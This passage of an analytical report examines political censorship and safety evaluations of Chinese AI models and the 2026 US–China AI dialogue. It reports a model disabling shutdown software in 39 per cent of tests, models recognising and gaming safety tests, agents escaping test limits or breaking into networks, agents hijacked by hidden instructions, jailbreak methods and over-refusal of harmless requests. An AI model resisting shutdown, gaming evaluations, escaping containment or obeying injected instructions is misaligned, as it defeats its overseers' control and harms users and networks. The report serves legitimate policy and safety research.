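| Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

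Averaged over all three settings, the four Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise people and 32.6 per cent of requests only to express an opinion. They refused 53.7 per cent of requests to mobilise people *in support of* the government, compared with 41.7 per cent of requests for criticism that involved no organising. This pattern is closer to the "social mobilisation" half of the filing test than to a simple ban on dissent. But researchers had found the same focus on organising in Chinese social media censorship by 2013, so developers may have inherited it from older practice. The American models were also more cautious about organising, though the effect was about half as large.

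The language of the request affected how models avoided helping. In Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 per cent of political requests, for instance by giving heavily qualified advice, compared with 2 per cent in English. The gap in outright refusals between Chinese and foreign settings was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. An audit that counts only refusals would therefore miss much of the control in Chinese, the language most users in China write in.

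Liu and colleagues tested priorities more directly by comparing 58 political requests with 58 equally harmful requests on other subjects. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded that of the other models by 18.4 percentage points more on political requests than on the rest, but the evidence is weak. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two equal groups, 17 would produce a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared. The political requests also concerned things like rigging elections and suppressing an opposition, which poorly match the speech that Chinese rules forbid.

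### Scores on the Chinese standard

Cui and colleagues tested 20 models in Chinese on 2,303 questions. Most came from a public test set created by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helped to draft the official standard, and the researchers added 203 on China's constitution. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote after learning from legal experts' corrections. Their verdicts matched those of a panel of three legal experts on 98.8 per cent of 249 sampled questions. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the verdicts counted as correct are debatable.

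On average, Chinese models complied more often in all six categories. Their lead was largest on the constitution and the core socialist values, and smallest on commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property. One would expect this ordering if developers had put most of their effort into the political parts of the standard.

The differences between individual models are less tidy:

| Model | Developer's country | Compliant answers |
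|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | US | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 | China | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | US | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | US | 76.0% |
| Yi-34B | China | 73.2% |

Five of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold. Their developers had no reason to train for a Chinese filing, so ordinary safety training meets much of the standard. These scores do not mean that Claude would pass a filing, because a model can also score well by refusing doubtful questions, which would count against it under the official limit on wrongful refusals.

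The results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, seem to conflict. Cui and colleagues told models to adopt a dangerous persona and not to refuse. Compliance fell only from 97.0 to 90.6 per cent for Chinese models, but from 88.6 to 61.4 per cent for foreign models. Liu and colleagues used a program that tried up to 64 rewordings of each request, and got answers to 74.5 per cent of the political requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. The most likely explanation is that Chinese models resist a crude instruction but not a persistent attacker, although the two teams also used different languages and questions.

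### Hosted services and downloadable weights

A developer can build political limits into a model's weights, so that every downloaded copy has them, or add filters to its own service. Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces. In separate manual tests, they found censorship of whole conversations and accounts. Ernie Bot, for instance, sometimes suggested a new topic and erased the conversation from the user's history. Their main results therefore probably understate the censorship that users of Chinese apps experience.

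Liu and colleagues cannot fully separate the effects of a model's weights from those of a provider's content filter either, because they counted a block by the filter, such as an error message from the Qwen service, as a refusal. On average, the two open-weight models they tested still refused more often when a request concerned China, which suggests that some limits are in the weights. But that average combines one Chinese and one American model, and the American models in the study showed a similar tendency.

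The official standard tests a model's output before any filter, which gives companies a reason to build political limits into the weights. If they do, a business in Berlin or Nairobi that downloads a Chinese model may also get some Chinese content control, even though the Interim Measures don't apply there.

### Hacking, pathogens and shutdown

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When a common jailbreak was used, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and downloaded malware in a simulated environment.

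CAISI later described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which makes it the clearest example of strict political limits alongside weak protection against misuse. The comparison is uneven, however, because CAISI's headline figure for malicious requests involved a jailbreak, and Liu and colleagues showed that political refusals can also fail under attack.

The American government had a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This stake does not make the measurements wrong, and CAISI's later findings were less one-sided.

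CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers used public jailbreaks, and none of the public hijacking attacks succeeded. However, it never refused the ten tasks that called for working exploits but had no openly malicious wording. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

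CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and tested the American models with their developers' public safeguards switched on. The results therefore compare the weights of GLM-5.2 alone with complete American products. This setup is realistic because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 and avoid any filter on Z.ai's service, but it is less fair for comparing how well the companies trained their models.

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The Straits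 Times reports that Kimi K3 bypassed the limits of a British test environment in August.

A less capable model can do less damage with the same weak safeguards, but Chinese developers are not far behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind it in April. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI's warning that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare" before similar abilities become available without the safeguards of closed models.

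Chinese groups have run their own tests of severe risks. Concordia AI's monitoring platform compares models from 15 developers worldwide on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises its first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. The report found that risk stayed low for the GPT and Claude families, while risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, and Grok, an American model from xAI, became much riskier in loss of control. Safeguards were poor in models from many countries. Only 15 per cent of all the models refused more than 80 per cent of one set of harmful biology questions.

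In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models against the warning lines in its own risk framework, placed every model it assessed in the green or yellow zone. By May 2026 Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold. According to Zhang and colleagues, CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk, partly because of how often non-professionals could obtain complete attack code.

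Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published an unusually detailed assessment of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group ran 34 evaluations and that the model did better than earlier V4 systems on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The Chinese filing tests include no comparable test.

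Fangcun warned that the model often appeared to recognise when it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models. Good results on shutdown or deception tests are therefore harder to interpret than bad ones.

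### What developers publish

Z.ai published benchmark results that presented GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model for coding but, according to CAISI, published none on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but did not publish the evaluations.

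Companies outside China are also secretive about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on areas such as transparency, risk assessment and governance. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with outside testers. Three companies failed: DeepSeek, xAI and France's Mistral, which came last. Mistral's home market has some of the strictest AI rules in the world, so the law is a poor guide to how an individual company scores.

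Chinese rules do little to encourage disclosure, since officials keep companies' safety assessments to themselves. Outside testers have to rely on public access. Fangcun, for example, used DeepSeek's public API and received no funding or special access from the company.

Some developers appear to be changing their practices anyway. Concordia AI's newsletter headlines from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi's move to curb cyber offence.

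### Separating the causes

There is direct evidence that companies changed their systems under official pressure over political answers. Pan and Xu cite the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign during which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. The account does not show how many of the refusals in an audit came from that pressure.

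Censored training text is another cause. Decades of online censorship had removed much material about protests and dissidents before any company collected data for a model, and the remaining text contains a lot of state media. Foreign developers train on some of the same text. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that examined Chinese media in CulturaX, an open training dataset. The peer-reviewed paper *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it covered.

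Companies may also refuse more than the rules require, since an unacceptable answer could lose them a filing, while an unnecessary refusal carries little risk. DeepSeek declined to give Pan and Xu travel advice on one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. No rule forbids that advice. Inability to distinguish criticism from mobilisation is a less likely reason for excessive refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests instead of helping with them, the three that never declined this task correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time.

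The effect of the 2023 rules on Chinese models' answers is hard to separate from the effects of training data and company caution, because the rules influence both. They require companies to filter their training data, and their vague prohibitions encourage caution. Researchers can more easily separate the effect of the AI rules from that of China's older censorship.

An obvious way to look for effects of the rules is to compare models from before and after August 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect. The only Chinese model from before that date in Pan and Xu's study, ChatGLM, refused least. Yi-34B, which came out before TC260 published its first test requirements in February 2024, also did poorly on Cui and colleagues' benchmark. Both results are consistent with the rules having an effect, but two models from different developers are weak evidence. ChatGLM's academic origins may also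 have made it more open. In addition, developers already faced some regulation that summer, because the deep synthesis provisions were in force and the CAC had published its draft of the Interim Measures in April.

Several other comparisons would help to isolate particular causes:

| Comparison | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| A base model and the chat version built from it | later training, in which companies teach a model to refuse |
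| The same weights on a private computer and through the developer's own service | filters on the service |
| Successive models from one developer, before and after August 2023, with foreign models from the same months as a control | the Interim Measures or another change in China at that time |
| Chinese and foreign open-weight models with similar training budgets | national rules or company priorities, since openness and money are alike |

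Protection against severe misuse may be weak partly because developers of open models have less incentive to spend money on safeguards that users can remove. However, Concordia AI found in 2025 that open and closed models were about equally safe in most areas, though not in biology. A lack of money may matter more. Thorough tests of biological or cyber risk need scarce specialists, and Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI.

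The lack of a binding Chinese rule on severe risks cannot be the whole explanation either. The American models that resisted CAISI's jailbreak in 2025 did so before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and placed requirements on their developers. If the CAC adds weapons or hacking to the filing tests, researchers could get clearer evidence by testing Chinese models from just before and after the change to see whether their safeguards improve faster than those of foreign models released in the same months.

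## The US–China dialogue of 2026 and China's own forums

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments published almost the same terms, but the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and China announced one on "artificial intelligence".

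The plan for a dialogue dates from the leaders' Beijing summit in May. Guo, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said afterwards that they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. An earlier channel, opened in Geneva in 2024, ended with the change of US administration, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society counts as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks.

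On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out probably made the proposal easier for Beijing to accept, since Chinese officials had complained about American restrictions at the Geneva meeting. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two sides had also held a first session of the new dialogue by 24 September.

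### Two names for one dialogue

The White House released its terms late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. The Chinese government listed eight points of consensus, and the Hong Kong agency 中通社 gives the wording on AI in *中國外交部：尊重美方"超級智能"提法* (2026).

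| | White House | Chinese text | Translation of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 | China–US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | 交流人工智能相关风险和惠益 | to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Timing | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | 下次对话将于今年11月举行 | the next dialogue will take place this November |
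| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | 人工智能事件的沟通渠道 | a communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the differences are slight. For instance, "by November" allows an earlier date than "in November". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese terms in English and also uses "AI" throughout.

The White House went further and said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Asked about the American term on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the US choice, and that the technology was still advancing and the parties could seek consensus as it did (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Chinese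 officials themselves went on saying "AI".

Trump said he wanted the term "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". He wanted the new term in all US documents, so it covers the chatbots and agents already on sale. Researchers normally use it to mean a machine that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. The Chinese text refers simply to AI, so the talks the presidents agreed to are not limited to that future technology.

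The two names therefore did not prevent agreement. Both governments accepted the same commitments, and each described them to its own public in its preferred terms. Geopolitechs' account of the 2024 talks suggests one reason Beijing may not have minded the title. In its view, China saw that dialogue as a pillar of the wider relationship, like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If Beijing still saw the talks this way in 2026, it would have cared more about holding them than about what the Americans called them.

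The commitments were also easy to accept whatever the technology was called, because a promise to exchange views does not require either government to decide which models it covers. The names would cause more trouble in an agreement to test every "super intelligence" before release. American officials might apply the term to all AI, while a Chinese reader of the literal translation, 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*), could reasonably take it to mean systems that do not yet exist.

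### What would count as an incident

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would tell the other. Bessent later said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

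As Bessent described it, the channel would cover an escape like that of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A warning from Washington would be most useful if escaped agents reached a Chinese network, because Chinese defenders might otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems."

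Kimi K3, the Chinese model that bypassed British test limits in August, is a harder case because the British government, which has no part in the US–China channel, was probably the first to know. Open-weight models are also difficult because if criminals download a Chinese one, remove its safeguards and use it in an attack, its developer and the Chinese government may both be unaware that it was involved.

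A government can also report only what companies tell it or what its own officials discover. The Interim Measures do not require a company to report that a model it uses only internally has deceived its testers or copied itself. Other laws might, particularly if the model damaged a network. Still, Beijing may find it easier to give notice of an accident with a public chatbot than of one inside a laboratory.

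The two sides could also disagree about how serious an incident is. The CAC has long been concerned about social mobilisation, and might regard AI-generated rumours that brought crowds onto the streets as a grave incident. American officials would be less likely to want an alert about such an incident. Because this disagreement would come from what each government fears, it would arise whether the channel was for "AI incidents" or "SI incidents".

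Some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### "Advanced models" and "large models"

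On 10 November Bessent described the plans for the next round in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

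Phoenix TV, a Chinese-language broadcaster based in Hong Kong, translated "advanced models" as "large models". This shifts the meaning slightly from ability to size, since a large model from 2021 would be far from advanced today.

However, one broadcaster's wording proves very little about the talks. A journalist working quickly would naturally use the everyday Chinese term, while official interpreters may have used the more exact *xianjin moxing*, which was already in TC260's framework. Showing that the translation caused a misunderstanding would require evidence that a Chinese official had acted on the wrong meaning.

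Testing leaves more room for misunderstanding, because two delegations could agree on "testing before release" while meaning different tests. The Chinese filing tests mostly concern political and social content, while American government testers have concentrated on hacking, dangerous biology and resistance to misuse.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, but also continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls.

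*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, keeps each leader's own term for the technology. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of "artificial intelligence" and said that it should always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

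Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons. However, Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military AI, and Xi's sentence about human control is too general to confirm the agreement.

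The rule's scope is also uncertain, because Bessent described it in several ways. He said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" the technology makes, at another that it covered "major military actions", and later that it covered the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would seem to forbid a ship's defence system from shooting down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer, but the other two might allow it. This difference matters far more to military commanders than whether the document uses the term AI or SI.

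BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither Xinhua's report nor the account of Bessent's interview contains the phrase "minimum guardrails", so the article is weak evidence of a separate agreement.

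It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due that month. Xinhua's report on Shenzhen does not mention a session, and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards are about what the two leaders agreed.

There are at least three possibilities. IANS guessed in September that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, the leaders may have considered the commitment fulfilled. Officials may have met without publicity, as they seem to have done before the Washington summit. Or the session may have been delayed. A fourth Trump–Xi meeting was planned for mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

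### American calls to slow down

Beijing was hearing calls from some Americans, including people in the AI industry, to slow the development of the most capable AI, but Trump did not support a slowdown. He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The dialogue did not commit either country to a slowdown, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

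The Chinese government did not take up the idea in its September statements on the dialogue. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on risks and for human control, neither of which necessarily requires slower development. Chinese officials give general reasons for continuing development. TC260 still puts development first in its safety framework, and in May Guo said that the two countries should make AI serve human progress and the well-being of the international community.

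These statements suggest what a Chinese negotiator might object to in the American proposals, though they were not made in reply to them. If both countries slowed down equally, the American lead would remain, and the chip controls that help maintain it might remain too. A Chinese official could easily see such a deal as a way to keep China permanently in second place.

American officials have the opposite worry. If only American companies paused for six months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the eight-month gap that CAISI estimated in April would shrink to about two months. This calculation is crude, since Chinese developers also learn from American releases and might advance more slowly without them. But it explains why it is hard to win support in Washington for a one-sided pause. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

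An agreement would thus have to deal with the two countries' relative position, which is much harder than agreeing on a term for the technology. Each side would want to know that the other had slowed down, but training inside a private data centre is difficult to observe from abroad. Bessent's alert proposal excluded chip controls, which made a small agreement possible, but a deal on pace could hardly leave them out.

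Other observers saw room for narrower agreements. Before the May summit, analysts named autonomous weapons, cybersecurity and AI-designed bioweapons as concerns that Trump and Xi shared. After the September summit, analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also described AI as a shared risk, though they expected competition to hinder cooperation. Self-improving AI could become another subject for talks. TC260 warned about it in September, and it is one of the main worries of Americans who want AI development to slow down. The two governments could share warning signs of it without first agreeing on a limit to the pace of development.

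### China's own forums

At a foreign ministry press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist asked whether China was changing its position, suggesting that the new channel followed American thinking. The journalist said that China had favoured broad multilateral cooperation, including ethical rules and procedures for human control, whereas Washington preferred a narrow arrangement for safety warnings between particular countries.

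Guo neither accepted nor rejected that description. The spokesman repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Beijing thus presented the bilateral dialogue as an addition to its multilateral policy. China gives up little by taking this position, because a warning channel with one country does not prevent it from promoting a global system elsewhere.

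China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China ratified its membership arrangements in November 2026, the same month as the Shenzhen summit. Its name refers to AI in general, not to safety, frontier models or any class of product. This general name suits an organization that hopes to attract developing countries, many of which have no frontier developer to regulate but want access to models, computing power and training.

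China had already called for a larger role for these countries at Bletchley. Open models help make the offer attractive because a government can run them on its own computers without depending on an American company. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. But openness also makes a dangerous model harder to recall, so a serious safety programme in the organisation would have to address one of China's main selling points.

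The organisation's relationship with the United Nations remains a difficulty. China wants the UN to be the main channel, yet it has put its diplomatic effort into a separate body that it proposed. The two can coexist if the organisation focuses on practical help and leaves general rules to the UN. If it starts to write rules, governments outside it may see it as a rival to the UN. Trump's opposition to global rules makes American membership unlikely in either case.

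Chinese experts have also led an international standard on the governance of generative AI. Its subject is closer to the term in the Interim Measures than to the Western categories of frontier or general-purpose models. But the title is weak evidence that other countries have accepted the Chinese approach, because "generative AI" is an ordinary English term. A standard can use it without copying the CAC's filing system, political content rules or exclusion for models the public cannot use.

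International standards are normally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. They often gain influence through purchasing, when customers ask suppliers to show that they follow a recognised standard. A software company in Brazil could adopt the Chinese-led standard for that reason without ever having to file anything with the CAC.
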